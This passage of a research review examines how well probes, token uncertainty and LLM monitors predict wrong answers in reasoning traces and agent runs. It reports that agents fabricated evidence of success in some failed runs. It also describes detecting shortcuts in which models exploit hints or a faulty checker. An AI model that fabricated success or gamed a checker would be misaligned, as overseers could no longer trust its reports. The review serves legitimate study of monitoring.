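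The results are clearer on unsatisfiable formulas, where the Llama and OLMo models usually failed by claiming that a satisfying assignment existed. Llama3-70B did so 80% of the time. In these wrong traces, the models searched less for contradictions and checked candidate assignments more. When Sourav and Balwani scored whole traces without the features tied to the answer, the AUROC was between 0.795 and 0.905. It fell to between 0.507 and 0.570 when they removed the sentences that gave the answer or leaned toward it. They conclude that these features can explain the failures afterwards but can't flag them while the model is still reasoning.

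These failures can be detected without monitoring the trace. The prompt asked for a satisfying assignment, and an unsatisfiable formula has none, so any assignment the model gives will fail at least one clause. Substituting the model's values into the clauses takes little work and catches every false claim of satisfiability that comes with an assignment.

### The proof-search prompt

The diagnosis was more useful for correcting the errors. If Llama3-70B was looking for an assignment when it should have been looking for a contradiction, a prompt could tell it to change its method. Sourav and Balwani wrote a prompt that told the model to pick a variable, split into cases, work out what each case forces, and claim "satisfiable" only after checking a complete assignment. Consider this formula:

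(A or B) and (A or not B) and (not A or B) and (not A or not B)

If A is true, the third clause forces B to be true and the fourth forces it to be false. If A is false, the first two clauses conflict in the same way. Both cases fail, so the formula is unsatisfiable.

On a set of unsatisfiable formulas, this prompt raised Llama3-70B's accuracy from 13.3% to 85.0% and corrected 44 of 52 false claims of satisfiability. A generic request to try again more carefully corrected only 6 of the 52 and gave an accuracy of 10.0%. The new traces also had a larger share of sentences in which the model searched for contradictions, 11.0% compared with 6.6%. The model could evidently do much better on these formulas than it did at first.

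The solver's labels determined which answers to retry, so this isn't an automatic repair. An operator could instead retry every answer whose assignment fails the substitution check, but that would also include satisfiable formulas for which the model chose the wrong values, and Sourav and Balwani didn't test the prompt on those. The prompt includes a hint that the formula may be unsatisfiable. Every formula in the test was unsatisfiable and the proofs weren't checked, so a model that always answered "unsatisfiable" would have scored 100%. The generic prompt was shorter and had no such hint, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the proof method.

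### Signatures that depend on the task and the model

Lee, Queen and Zou (2026), in *ReasonOps*, looked for signatures across a much wider range of text, using 44,662 traces from 12 reasoning models on eight benchmarks. They grouped sentences by their first three words, without using any information about which answers were right, and found seven recurring moves, which they call operators. For example, "Wait, let me" signals backtracking, and "so the answer" signals an inference.

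They then trained a small model to predict correctness from the sequence of operators alone. They compared only traces of the same problem, to control for difficulty. Its AUROC was 0.605 after 10% of the trace, 0.664 after 50% and 0.701 at the end. Counting sentences that began with "wait" gave about 0.60 on full traces, and having the model that wrote the traces judge them gave 0.512. The operator model did better on AIME problems, reaching 0.740 at the halfway point.

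This is evidence of a modest early signal, but the comparison mixes traces from all 12 models for each problem. In a separate test, a classifier used the operators and opening phrases to identify which model wrote a trace, with an average AUROC of 0.987. A predictor could therefore do well partly by recognizing the stronger models by their style. This is an inference, because Lee and colleagues didn't report a test that held both the problem and the model fixed. They collected up to five traces per model for each problem, so such a test should be possible wherever a model got the same problem both right and wrong.

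How well an operator predicted correctness also depended on problem difficulty. On problems that most models solved, correct traces contained far more direct moves, such as drawing inferences and stating facts, than hedging or backtracking. The gap between the two kinds of move predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.76. On problems that fewer than a third of the models solved, the AUROC was 0.48, which is about chance, so a monitor tuned on easy problems would fail on hard ones.

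Trace length is equally unreliable. *Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model on competition mathematics. Its wrong traces were much longer than its correct ones, whereas the wrong traces in the main satisfiability comparison were shorter. The extra length came mostly after the error, as the model kept building on a false premise in sentences that each looked reasonable.

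Zhu and colleagues also located where the errors began. Gemini 3 Pro, with human checks, marked each passage that introduced an error preventing a correct answer. More than 85% of these passages fell in the first 30% of the trace. A monitor that becomes reliable only in the second half would miss the start of nearly all these failures, though it could still save the remaining computation. The figure partly reflects the length of the wrong traces, since the more a model writes after a mistake, the earlier the mistake appears as a fraction of the trace. The graders also labeled the errors in hindsight and wouldn't have counted an error that the model later corrected.

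Some attempts that fail after an early error could still have succeeded. Zhu and colleagues restarted failed traces from the last valid passage before the onset, and in more than 20% of them at least one new continuation reached the right answer. From the text up to that passage, a perfect monitor could have estimated the risk of failure but not predicted which continuation the model would write. They also found a spike in token-level uncertainty at the onset, which a monitor of wording alone can't detect.

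### What a step means depends on what came before

A word such as "alternatively" can mark a mistake in one place and good reasoning in another. *ARBOR* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which Qwen3-8B split a logic puzzle into two cases. It abandoned one case that could still have led to the solution, and later left the other after ruling it out. A rule that looks for switching words flags both steps, but only the earlier one was a mistake. Across the paper's data, about half of the flagged steps left a line of reasoning that was in fact a dead end.

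ARBOR tries to distinguish these cases by tracking what the model has established. A language model classifies each step as one of seven operations, such as deriving a result or closing a branch. A program uses the classified steps to build a tree of results and open possibilities, and task-specific checks determine whether a new result follows and whether an abandoned branch could still succeed. Human experts confirmed 78% of the steps that ARBOR flagged as unsupported deductions. They confirmed only 32% of its flags for premature switching, not much better than the 27% confirmed when switching words were used as the flag.

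The odds of a wrong answer depended strongly on the type of failure. Among traces of the same length on the same task, those containing a result that didn't follow from earlier ones had 2.9 times the odds of ending in a wrong answer, while those that rechecked an unchanged result had 0.37 times the odds. Repeated checking was associated with right answers here, but with wrong ones in the main satisfiability comparison.

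In *TRACES*, Belkhiter, Tirupathi and colleagues (2026) found something similar in reasoning models' correct traces, where verification became more common after the model first reached the right answer. They used this shift to end the reasoning early, which cut token use by 20% to 50% on standard benchmarks at similar accuracy. They measured the shift only in traces that ended correctly, so a monitor can't use it to tell whether an answer is right.

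ARBOR's failure counts improved on a simple but strong baseline, which used trace length and task identity to separate wrong from correct traces with an AUROC of 0.86.

Li, Wang and colleagues also tested whether the state of the tree could predict a bad step before the model wrote it. They compared steps where a failure occurred with similar steps where it could have occurred but didn't. In the 24 Game, where the player combines four numbers to make 24, the AUROC ranged from 0.59 to 0.91 depending on the type of failure. When the failure was a result that didn't follow from earlier ones, the AUROC was 0.78, compared with 0.71 for a classifier that used only the recent operations and the position in the trace.

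This is closer to predicting errors than forecasting the final answer is, because the prediction comes before the faulty step. The results were weaker on the other two tasks, logic puzzles and planning with blocks. The method also needs a task with a finite search space and rules that a program can check, and for many such tasks a program could check the final answer too. Li, Wang and colleagues report no alarm thresholds or lead times, and they haven't tested whether acting on the predictions prevents failures.

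### Agents that notice a problem and carry on

Agents give a monitor more to read because each step of a run usually contains reasoning and an action, such as a terminal command, and the action's results come back as text. In *Strained Coherence*, Pandya, Zhang and Lyu (2026) looked for runs in which a coding agent states a conflict and then acts without resolving it.

In one task, the agent had to recover a causal graph in which a node called U had no parents. Its algorithm returned two arrows pointing into U, and the agent wrote that this contradicted the constraint. The agent then reversed the arrows without looking into why the algorithm had produced them, and the run failed.

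Claude Sonnet 4.6 searched for this pattern in 44 runs by a Qwen3.5 agent. Of the 16 runs it flagged, 15 failed, compared with 13 of the 28 it didn't flag. The first flagged statement came a median of nine steps before the end, when 84% of the run was over. But Sonnet read the entire run before it flagged anything, so a live monitor might not flag the run at the same step.

Counting words predicted failure almost as well as the judge did, so the judge may not have been necessary. Pandya and colleagues counted words such as "however", "wait" and "contradicts" in the agent's thinking. Of the 21 runs with the most such words, 19 failed, compared with 9 of the other 23. Of the 16 runs with the highest counts, 14 failed, one fewer than among the 16 that the judge flagged. Unlike a word count, though, the judge also identifies the conflict that the agent ignored.

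The result was weaker for a second agent, based on Gemma4-31B. Of its runs, 9 of the 12 flagged and 17 of the 31 unflagged failed, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Thirteen of the runs contained no thinking text, so the judge had nothing to flag in them.

The agents also failed in most of their runs, which raises the judge's precision. On the Qwen runs, the judge flagged 54% of failures and 6% of successes. If the agent failed in only 10% of runs and those rates stayed the same, about half of the flagged runs would be successes.

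### When an agent's run becomes unrecoverable

*Failure as a Process* gives context for such late flags by identifying when the stages of failure occurred in 1,184 failed runs. The runs came from seven models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, working on terminal tasks with three agent programs. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the labels, and two people reviewed every failed run and decided the final labels.

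The median failed run had 27 steps. The decisive error came at a median of step 7, the agent passed the point after which it never recovered at about step 12, and the first visible sign of failure appeared at about step 16. Within a single run, the median gap between the decisive error and the point of no recovery was one step, so an operator would often have almost no time to intervene.

In one GPT-5 run, a command to enter the project's folder failed at step 2 without an error message, and the agent assumed it had worked. By step 6, the agent was committed to building a website in the wrong place. No error appeared until step 23, when the agent tried to save its work. Steps 7 to 22 looked like normal progress, so a monitor searching for signs of doubt would have found little.

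The researchers then tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 as a live monitor that read only the first part of a run and judged whether the run had already passed the point of no recovery. The test used 2,659 prefixes from 300 failed and 300 successful runs. The monitor's alarms were right 82% of the time, but it caught only 18.2% of the cases when given just the task's name, and 28.8% when also given the task's core requirements. Its median lead over the point of no recovery was zero, and it flagged only 3.7% to 8.7% of failures before that point. On early prefixes of successful runs, it raised false alarms 2% to 3% of the time.

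The requirements helped most with failures where the agent had ignored one of them, raising the share caught from 3% to 22%. For failures caused by the environment, such as a missing dependency, the share rose only from 38% to 42%, since those problems were already visible in the agent's behavior. The low detection rate was thus partly due to the monitor's limited knowledge of the task, and a stronger monitor might also do better.

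A mistake alone is a poor reason to stop a run, because in 71% of successful runs the agent recovered from at least one error. In 26% of failed runs, the agent fabricated evidence of success, usually after it could no longer recover. Running the task's tests would expose these failures, which a monitor could miss if it read only the agent's final report.

These dates depend on human judgment about which error was decisive. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (Shen, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested similar labels by restarting agents from different points in failed runs and measuring how often they then succeeded. At 66% of the steps that four AI judges had labeled as the first mistake, the chance of success didn't drop. The human labels in *Failure as a Process* may be better, and they mark the decisive error instead of the first one. But that study didn't use restarts,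 which are a stronger test than hindsight.

On long web searches, reading the trace had a clearer advantage before the run ended. In *Last Step Matters* (2026), GLM-5.1 monitored an agent, GLM-4.7, on hard research questions and saw only the steps taken so far. Halfway through, the monitor's predictions of failure had an AUROC of 0.680, compared with 0.560 for the agent's stated confidence. At the end, the agent's stated confidence was the better predictor, with an AUROC of 0.933 compared with 0.806 for the monitor.

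### Comparing the reported lead times

The lead times in these studies can't be ranked, because the studies use different units and measure to different events. *Strained Coherence* measures its nine steps to the end of the attempt. If those runs resembled the ones in *Failure as a Process*, where recovery typically became impossible less than halfway through, most flags raised 84% of the way through came too late to save the run. This is only a rough inference, since the two studies used different agents and versions of the benchmark.

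The table includes the repetition-loop probes for comparison, although they use activations instead of text. They are the only monitors in the table whose lead is measured to the start of the failure.

| Study | Median lead | Measured to | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sourav and Balwani, satisfiable formulas | Llama3-8B: 23 sentences; OLMo2-13B: 17.5; Llama3-70B: 0 | Start of the final answer | Not reported |
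| Pandya and colleagues, coding agents | Qwen3.5: 9 steps; Gemma4: 5 steps | End of the run | 1 of 16 successful runs; 3 of 17 |
| *Failure as a Process*, coding agents | 0 steps | Point of no recovery | 2% to 3% of early prefixes of successful runs |
| De Negri and colleagues, repetition loops (frozen probes) | Apertus: 172 tokens; Llama: 137 tokens; Mistral: 108 tokens late | First token of the loop | Budget of 5% of healthy responses |

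## Warning signs in token probabilities and activations

A model's token probabilities and activations may contain signs of a wrong answer that its wording doesn't show. Several studies report that a probe can predict, after a few tokens of reasoning or even before the model writes anything, whether the final answer will be right. Others find little signal until the end. The disagreement matters because an early signal may come from the difficulty of the question rather than the solution.

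### How a probe is built

Afzal, Matthes and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing Before Saying*, used a typical recipe:

1. *Collect prefixes.* Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B solved mathematics problems from three sources: AQuA (multiple-choice algebra), olympiads and Chinese school exercises. Afzal and colleagues recorded the activations before the first token and after each tenth of the solution.
2. *Label them by outcome.* Every prefix got the label of its final answer, right or wrong. Human annotators checked the test answers for Llama, and GPT-4o mini labeled the rest.
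3. *Fit a classifier.* For each prefix, the classifier received the 4,096 activations of one layer at the last token. It was a small neural network that learned to predict the label.
4. *Test it on unseen questions.* Each combination of model and source had about 10,000 training examples and 1,000 test examples. Half of the answers were right, so guessing would score 50%.

Many probes are simpler than this. A linear probe computes the chance of a wrong answer as:

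p(wrong) = σ(w · h + b)

Here h is the list of activations, w is the list of weights the probe learns, b is a constant, and σ maps the result to a value between 0 and 1. The probe can only add up weighted activations, so if it predicts well, the activations must contain the information in a fairly direct form.

Before a model generated its first token, Afzal and colleagues' probes predicted its success with 60% to 76.4% accuracy. Probing later in the solution improved accuracy in some cases but not others. For Mistral on AQuA, accuracy rose from 64.7% before the first token to 80.2% at the end of the solution, while for Llama on olympiad problems it fell slightly, from 76.4% to 75.9%.

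Afzal and colleagues also interrupted Llama partway through its solutions and asked for the answer. Only 21 of 100 replies matched the model's final answer when it was interrupted 30% of the way through olympiad problems. The probe was already 73.8% accurate at that point, so it could apparently estimate the model's chances of success before the model had an answer to state. The interruption test is rough, though, since only 57 of 100 replies matched even when the solution was 99% complete.

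### Judging an answer that is already written

A probe can also judge an answer the model has just written, instead of forecasting one. Reasoning models often reach an answer, write "wait" and try again, so one trace may contain several answers. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, split traces at such words and used Gemini 2.0 Flash to find the answer in each part and label it right or wrong. Their probes judged each answer from the activations at the end of its part. They tested six open-weight reasoning models, five of them trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, on three mathematics benchmarks and KnowLogic, a set of logic questions.

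For the 8-billion-parameter Llama version, the probes had an AUROC of 0.82 on GSM8K, 0.84 on MATH, 0.80 on AIME and 0.67 on KnowLogic. For a larger model based on Qwen, the AUROC on AIME exceeded 0.9. The probes transferred well between GSM8K and MATH, but one trained on GSM8K scored only 0.56 on KnowLogic. Their probabilities transferred less well than their rankings. On AIME, probes trained on the other benchmarks gave probabilities that were off by 25 to 31 percentage points on average, so an alarm threshold chosen on one benchmark could be badly wrong on another.

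Zhang, Chen and colleagues then tried to predict whether each intermediate answer would be correct before the model wrote it. On MATH, the probe's accuracy was about 65% a tenth of the way to the answer, 69% halfway and 79% at the answer itself. This is some evidence that correctness can be predicted in advance, but the prediction was about the next answer in the trace, which the model might still correct. The researchers also tested stopping the model once the probe gave an answer a high probability of being right, which saved up to 24% of the tokens without reducing the model's accuracy.

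### Uncertainty in token probabilities

Token probabilities are easier to use than activations because they need no special access to the model's layers. The most common summary of them is entropy, which measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

The entropy of the next-token distribution is 0 bits if one token has a probability of 100%, 1 bit if two tokens have 50% each, and 2 bits if four have 25% each.

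In *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"*, Grünefeld, Højer and colleagues (2026) tracked entropy and two related measures through each trace. The first related measure depends only on the probability of the chosen token. The second uses the model's gradients to estimate how well its training data supports the token. The researchers summarized each measure's curve with five numbers: its average near the start, in the middle and near the end, its slope, and how closely it follows a straight line. A simple classifier then used these numbers to predict whether the final answer was right.

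The tests covered five models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. On GSM8K, the classifier's AUROC ranged from 0.727 to 0.807, compared with 0.491 to 0.728 for Self-Certainty, an existing measure that reduces the whole trace to one confidence score. Entropy alone scored between 0.684 and 0.788, so much of the useful information came from token probabilities. Wrong traces generally had higher entropy throughout, and their entropy fell less as the trace progressed. Results were much less consistent on ProntoQA, a set of artificial logic problems, where the classifier scored 0.799 for Llama-3.1-8B but only 0.519 for Qwen-2.5.

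The best AUROC on GSM8K using only the first 300 tokens was 0.801, almost the same as on full traces. But 300 tokens may not be early in a solution. In the study by Afzal and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B's solutions to AQuA problems averaged 287 tokens. If the GSM8K solutions were about as long, the first 300 tokens would include most or all of many solutions from the models that don't write long traces.

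### Early signals and late signals

David makes the strongest claim of an early signal in *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models*. David tested Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on 750 easy and 750 hard problems from MATH. A linear probe on the first four tokens of reasoning predicted whether the final answer would be correct with an AUROC of 0.84. After eight tokens, a baseline that combined entropy and length had an AUROC of 0.59, more than 0.21 below the probe's.

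David found that the probe's score fell with longer prefixes because of a selection artifact, not because the signal faded. Short solutions to easy questions had already ended, so the number of traces fell from 1,500 at four tokens to 566 at 512, and a growing share of the remaining traces came from hard questions. Within the easy group and the hard group, the probe's accuracy stayed nearly constant. A fair test of whether a signal grows or fades therefore has to use the same traces at every position.

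The mixture of easy and hard questions also helps explain the high score at four tokens. Qwen3-8B solved 85.1% of the easy problems and 32.1% of the hard ones, so a predictor given only each problem's group would have an AUROC of about 0.77. David's probe scored 0.77 on easy problems alone and 0.72 on hard ones alone, so its predictions relied on more than the difference between the groups. But problems within each group also vary in difficulty, and the probe may have been detecting that variation.

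David limited each solution to 512 tokens, and 566 traces reached that limit, nearly as many as the roughly 620 that were wrong, judging by Qwen3-8B's success rates. Many of the failures may therefore have been unfinished solutions. If so, the probe was partly predicting which questions need long solutions.

Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, also found an early signal. For Qwen2.5-3B on MATH-500 problems, a probe on the first reasoning step had an AUROC of 0.787, compared with 0.800 for the complete trace. With only 89 traces, the 95% confidence interval for the first step was 0.634 to 0.840. For a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, the first-step AUROC was 0.686.

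By contrast, Sun, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Reasoning as Trajectories*, found that the activations of right and wrong solutions diverge late in the reasoning. They had Llama-3.1-8B solve GSM8K problems in numbered steps and measured how far the activations moved from one step to the next. Between the first two steps, the average distance was 170.1 in right solutions and 169.8 in wrong ones. Between the last step and the final answer, it was 115.0 in right solutions and 101.6 in wrong ones. Classifiers that predicted correctness from the early steps had an average AUROC of 0.61 to 0.63 across the model's layers. Those that used the late steps averaged 0.83 and reached 0.87 at the best layer.

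The late activations predicted errors better than length or token uncertainty did. Their AUROC was 0.852 when averaged over three training runs, compared with 0.649 for the number of steps alone and 0.765 for features based on token probabilities. But the late features include the activations immediately before the marker that introduces the final answer. By then the model has finished its steps and has probably written the result in the last one, so the classifier may be evaluating an existing answer, much as the probes of Zhang, Chen and colleagues did. It also leaves almost no time to intervene. The classifier transferred poorly, scoring 0.73 on MATH-500, 0.64 on MMLU and 0.60 on GSM8K solutions without the numbered format.

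### Difficulty of the question or error in the attempt

A signal that is present before the model writes anything can only come from the question and how well the model tends to handle such questions, not from an error in the trace. The same may be true of a signal found after four tokens.

Suppose a model attempts an easy question ten times and gets nine right, then attempts a hard question ten times and gets one right. A monitor scores each attempt based only on the question, giving every attempt at the easy one a high score for success and every attempt at the hard one a low score. There are 100 ways to pair a right attempt with a wrong one. The monitor ranks 81 pairs correctly and one incorrectly. In the other 18 pairs, both attempts are at the same question, so they tie and count half. The AUROC is 0.90, even though the scores don't distinguish right from wrong attempts at the same question.

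Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, gives the general formula:

pooled AUROC = λ · (AUROC within questions) + (1 − λ) · (AUROC between questions)

λ is the share of right-wrong pairs in which both attempts are at the same question. In the example it is 0.18. A monitor that responds only to the question always scores 0.5 within questions, so any score reliably above that must come from the attempt. If the researchers collect only one solution per question, λ is zero and the AUROC measures nothing but comparisons between questions. Afzal, David, Grünefeld, Sun and their colleagues all had the model choose its likeliest token every time, which gives one solution per question. None of their main results can separate a difficult question from a failing attempt.

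Using 192,000 solutions by DeepSeek-R1, Bulut predicted each attempt's outcome from how often the model's other attempts at the same problem succeeded. This gave an AUROC of 0.873 without any information from the trace. Bulut also rebuilt the closest published early probe, apparently David's, on public data with several attempts per problem. After four tokens, its AUROC was 0.849 overall but 0.496 among attempts at the same problem, where it was indistinguishable from chance at all ten positions tested. A different probe, designed to detect differences between attempts, showed only a small effect that came mostly from three problems.

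Token probabilities have the same weakness. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (2026) tested several measures of token certainty, including the logit gap, which is usually the difference between the model's raw scores for its two most likely tokens. The logit gap ranked right traces above wrong ones 80.1% of the time when the two traces answered different questions, but only 58.3% when they answered the same one. About 99% of the pairs involved different questions, so the overall AUROC of 0.799 barely reflected the weak result within questions.

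There is also direct evidence that activations contain information about difficulty. *Easy to Solve, Hard to Break?* (2026) measured the difficulty of 497 competition problems by how many tokens a Qwen model used on them, regardless of whether its answers were right. Probes on four models predicted this measure with rank correlations of 0.77 to 0.79, where 1 is a perfect ordering.

Yuan and colleagues compared attempts at the same question by generating five solutions to each of 50 problems and examining the 13 to 24 problems per model that had both right and wrong solutions. For three of four models, the probe gave the wrong solutions clearly higher error scores, by 0.55 to 0.69 standard deviations. If the scores were roughly bell-shaped, this would correspond to an AUROC of about 0.65 to 0.69 within questions, well below the 0.953 that the probe reached for Qwen2.5-3B across questions.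 The difference was only 0.13 for Qwen2.5-14B, and for the reasoning model the wrong solutions scored slightly lower, though on only 14 problems. This check seems to have used the probe for complete traces, so it is evidence that activations eventually reflect the quality of an attempt, but it doesn't show that they do so at the first step.

The table shows what each study compared. Scores are AUROCs unless marked as accuracy.

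| Study | Models and tasks | Prediction point | Score | Baseline | Compared attempts at the same question? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Afzal and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, three mathematics sets | Before the first token | 60%–76.4% accuracy | 53.5%–69.1% accuracy, text classifier on the question | No |
| David | Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, MATH | After 4 tokens | 0.84 | 0.59, entropy and length after 8 tokens | No, but scored easy and hard questions separately |
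| Yuan and colleagues | Qwen2.5-3B, MATH-500 | After the first step | 0.787 | 0.590, text classifier | Apparently only for complete traces |
| Grünefeld and colleagues | Five models, GSM8K | After 300 tokens; full trace | Up to 0.801; up to 0.807 | Up to 0.728, Self-Certainty on the full trace | No |
| Sun and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | Just before the final answer | Up to 0.87 | 0.765, token probabilities | No |
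| Bulut, rebuilt early probe | DeepSeek-R1 family, public data | After 4 tokens | 0.849 overall, 0.496 within questions | 0.5 within questions, for any question-only score | Yes |

Bulut also ran a new test with two small models, Gemma-4 E4B and Ministral-3 3B, and chose the analysis before seeing the results. The baseline used only facts available before the model started, such as the problem's rated difficulty, topic and length, and had an AUROC of 0.83. Adding 15 measurements of token probabilities and activations from the first 512 tokens raised the AUROC to 0.85. With only 17 problems in the test set, the confidence interval for the gain ran from −0.054 to +0.167, so the test can't rule out a moderate benefit.

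Differences in problem difficulty could explain much of the conflict between early and late signals. David deliberately mixed easy and hard problems, so information about the question was very useful from the first token. Sun and colleagues used GSM8K problems, which are all at grade-school level, and their early classifiers did little better than chance. Song and colleagues' monitor started at chance on the hardest MATH-500 problems and improved late. The studies also differ in their models and methods, so this explanation isn't certain, but it fits the results better than the idea that the first few tokens determine the outcome.

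Kirin's early probe may be an exception. From attempts at the same logic question, it usually picked out the correct one, though perhaps by detecting how soon the answer would come. So on some tasks, attempts may differ early.

Some outcomes can't be predicted early because they haven't been decided. Bulut cut traces at various points and let the model continue from each cut several times. Of 148 cuts where the first four continuations gave mixed results, 55 still had three to five successes after eight continuations. From those points, even a perfect monitor could only estimate the chance of success as about even.

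An operator could still use a measure of difficulty to send hard questions to a stronger model or a human reviewer before the model starts reasoning. But the measure can't help the operator decide whether to stop one attempt and start another at the same question, because both attempts would get the same score.

### Following a score through the trace

A monitor that produces a score at every step can combine the scores, so that one odd reading doesn't trigger an alarm. Song and colleagues do this with a Bayesian filter. It assumes that the trace is in either a reliable or an unreliable state, and that it may switch between them. With each new signal, such as a phrase that suggests self-correction, the filter updates the odds:

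new odds of reliable = old odds × (how common the signal is in reliable traces / how common it is in unreliable ones)

If the trace has a 60% probability of being reliable, the odds are 1.5 to 1. A signal that is twice as common in unreliable traces as in reliable ones halves the odds to 0.75 to 1, a probability of about 43%.

The filter often improved the probabilities without improving the ranking. Song and colleagues assessed the probabilities with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (lower is better), and the ranking with AUROC. On RIMO-N, filtering a single numerical score lowered the Brier score by 0.163 compared with a moving average, but its AUROC was 0.043 below that of the best baseline. Better probabilities make thresholds easier to set, but they don't help the monitor separate right traces from wrong ones. The ranking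 improved mainly when the filter received richer signals, such as text markers or groups of similar activations. On the hardest MATH-500 problems, the AUROC with text markers was still 0.069 higher than that of a more flexible classifier that used the same prefixes.

Chrabaszcz, Szymczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring the Internal Monologue*, ran a probe at every token of the reasoning traces of four models on four safety and mathematics datasets. They then measured features of the resulting score curve, such as its trend, its volatility and how long it stayed high. These features separated outcomes better than a single score. Pooling information across tokens by taking the maximum gave AUROCs of up to 0.95, while taking the average or using only the last token gave results near chance. Some of the curve features divide the reasoning into thirds, so they can be computed only after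 the trace is finished.

The curve can also show when a model becomes confident in its answer. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) used this timing in *When Confidence Rises Too Early* to detect shortcuts, where a model gets its answer from a hint or a loophole and then writes a plausible derivation. After each reasoning step, they measured the entropy of the model's probabilities at the point where it would state its answer. Low entropy means the model already favors one answer. They summed the model's confidence over the whole trace, so a model that was confident from the start got a high score.

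The researchers created shortcuts for math problems in three ways. In the first, the prompt gave the correct answer as a Stanford professor's opinion. In the second, they trained the model on problems whose answer always matched the question number. In the third, they trained it with a faulty checker that also accepted any number divisible by 5. A solution counted as a shortcut if its answer passed only because of the hint or the fault.

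Confidence rose earlier in the shortcut solutions. For Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, the score detected them better than GPT-4o did by reading the text. The table gives F1 scores, which combine precision and recall and have a maximum of 1.

| Shortcut in mathematics | Confidence curve | GPT-4o reading the trace |
|---|---|---|
| Professor's hint | 0.732 | 0.641 |
| Answer as question number | 0.904 | 0.622 |
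| Faulty checker | 0.906 | 0.602 |

But a shortcut can still lead to the right answer. It always did in the first two cases, because the hint was correct. Only the faulty checker produced shortcuts with wrong answers. A model may also be confident early because the question is easy for it. Early confidence therefore suggests that the answer may not depend on the written steps, but it predicts an error only if there is some reason to think the shortcut leads to a wrong answer.

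### Activations compared with text

Most of these studies report that activations predict outcomes better than text does, but the models used to read the text were often weak. Afzal and colleagues used BERT, a small language model from 2018 that is good at classifying text but can't solve the problems. For predictions made before the first token, BERT was given only the question, and the probe beat it by 1.6 to 7.3 percentage points. So the wording of the question already provided much of what the probe could detect. For complete AQuA solutions by Mistral, BERT reached 71.8%, perhaps because Mistral's wrong solutions often included claims that the answer options were mistaken.

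Yuan and colleagues found a larger gap on the first step, where the probe on activations scored 0.787 and the text classifier scored 0.590. The text classifier relied on which words appeared and how often, so it couldn't tell whether a calculation was right. When asked to rate its confidence, the model gave its wrong solutions an average of 4.55 out of 5 and its right ones 4.87, so stated confidence was a poor warning of errors. The evidence doesn't establish Yuan and colleagues' conclusion that the model conceals its errors. A probe can find a pattern in the activations even if the model has no way to report it, and part of that pattern may reflect the difficulty of the question.

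*Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?* (NeurIPS 2025 workshop) compared ways to predict from a model's reasoning whether its final response would be unsafe. A linear probe did significantly better than human readers, highly capable language models and trained text classifiers, all of which used the reasoning text. The text often misled both the people and the classifiers. The probe also worked on early parts of the reasoning.

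This is good evidence that activations can contain information that capable readers miss. It is less clear whether this holds for wrong answers. A harmful response may depend on a decision to comply that doesn't appear in the text, whereas a mathematical error is often visible there, and a capable reader can check it. Li and colleagues found that text classifiers did about as well as probes at detecting which steps a security analysis contained. A fair test for wrong answers would compare a probe with a strong model that reads the same prefix, using right and wrong attempts at the same question.

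### Locating the wrong step

An accurate forecast of the final answer doesn't show which step is wrong. Outcome probes learn only from final answers, so a high score at step 6 might reflect an error in step 6, an error in step 2 or a hard question.

Spikes in uncertainty don't solve this problem. Grünefeld and colleagues examined Qwen 3's answer to a question about how much more likely one die-roll result was than another. The model correctly found probabilities of 50% and 25%, but then chose to report their ratio, 200%, instead of their difference, 25%, which was the expected answer. Uncertainty spiked at that choice, around token 500, to about 2.4 times the average of the surrounding text. But there were many earlier spikes, and the largest came at the opening of the trace and at the "Final Answer" heading. A correct solution to a similar question also had a spike where the model chose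 the difference. A reader who didn't already know where the error was couldn't have found it from the spikes.

If a warning doesn't show where the error is, an operator can do little more than ask the model to continue or try again. Sun and colleagues tested this by prompting the model for another step whenever their classifier predicted a wrong answer. This corrected 26 of the 90 wrong solutions that the classifier flagged but made 14 right ones wrong, so accuracy rose by less than one percentage point. Yuan and colleagues tried to remove the error signal from the activations while the model was writing, but this did little to prevent errors because the signal accompanied them without causing them. Accuracy changed by between −6 and +4 percentage points, depending on the model and how strongly they suppressed the signal.

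In *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues at Meta (2025) do examine single steps. They first replace parts of the model with transcoders, components that imitate the originals using a small number of more interpretable features. For each reasoning step, they then work backwards from the model's output and keep the strongest influences on it. This produces an attribution graph, which shows which input tokens and features contributed to the output and how strongly. A classifier uses the graph's structure to predict whether the step is correct.

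According to Grünefeld and colleagues, the graph method reached an AUROC of 0.702 for Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K, compared with 0.783 for their own uncertainty curves. The two figures are hard to compare, because the graphs describe individual steps and the curves predict whether the final answer is correct. The graph method also needs the model's weights and a set of trained transcoders. It builds each graph from a step that the model has already computed, so it can detect a faulty step before the final answer appears but can't predict that a step will be faulty.

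## How often a wrong step leads to a wrong answer

A monitor can use a false step to predict a wrong answer only if false steps usually lead to wrong answers. In the Euclid example, a mistake in the second division had no effect on the answer. Reasoning models also abandon approaches and correct themselves, so a long trace may contain many mistakes and still reach the correct answer.

### Which steps an answer rests on

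Lee, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *ReasoningFlow*, studied what happens to false steps after a model writes them. Their method divides a trace into short pieces, usually sentences, and labels each with its role, such as planning, reasoning, assumption or conclusion. It then draws arrows from earlier pieces to later ones that depend on them or respond to them. Some arrows run from a premise to the result the model infers from it, and others run from a statement to a later one that contradicts or corrects it.

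In one chemistry trace, the model adds up the weight of a group of atoms and gets 31, writes "wait", and then gets 45. An arrow marks 45 as a correction of 31, and only 45 leads to the answer.

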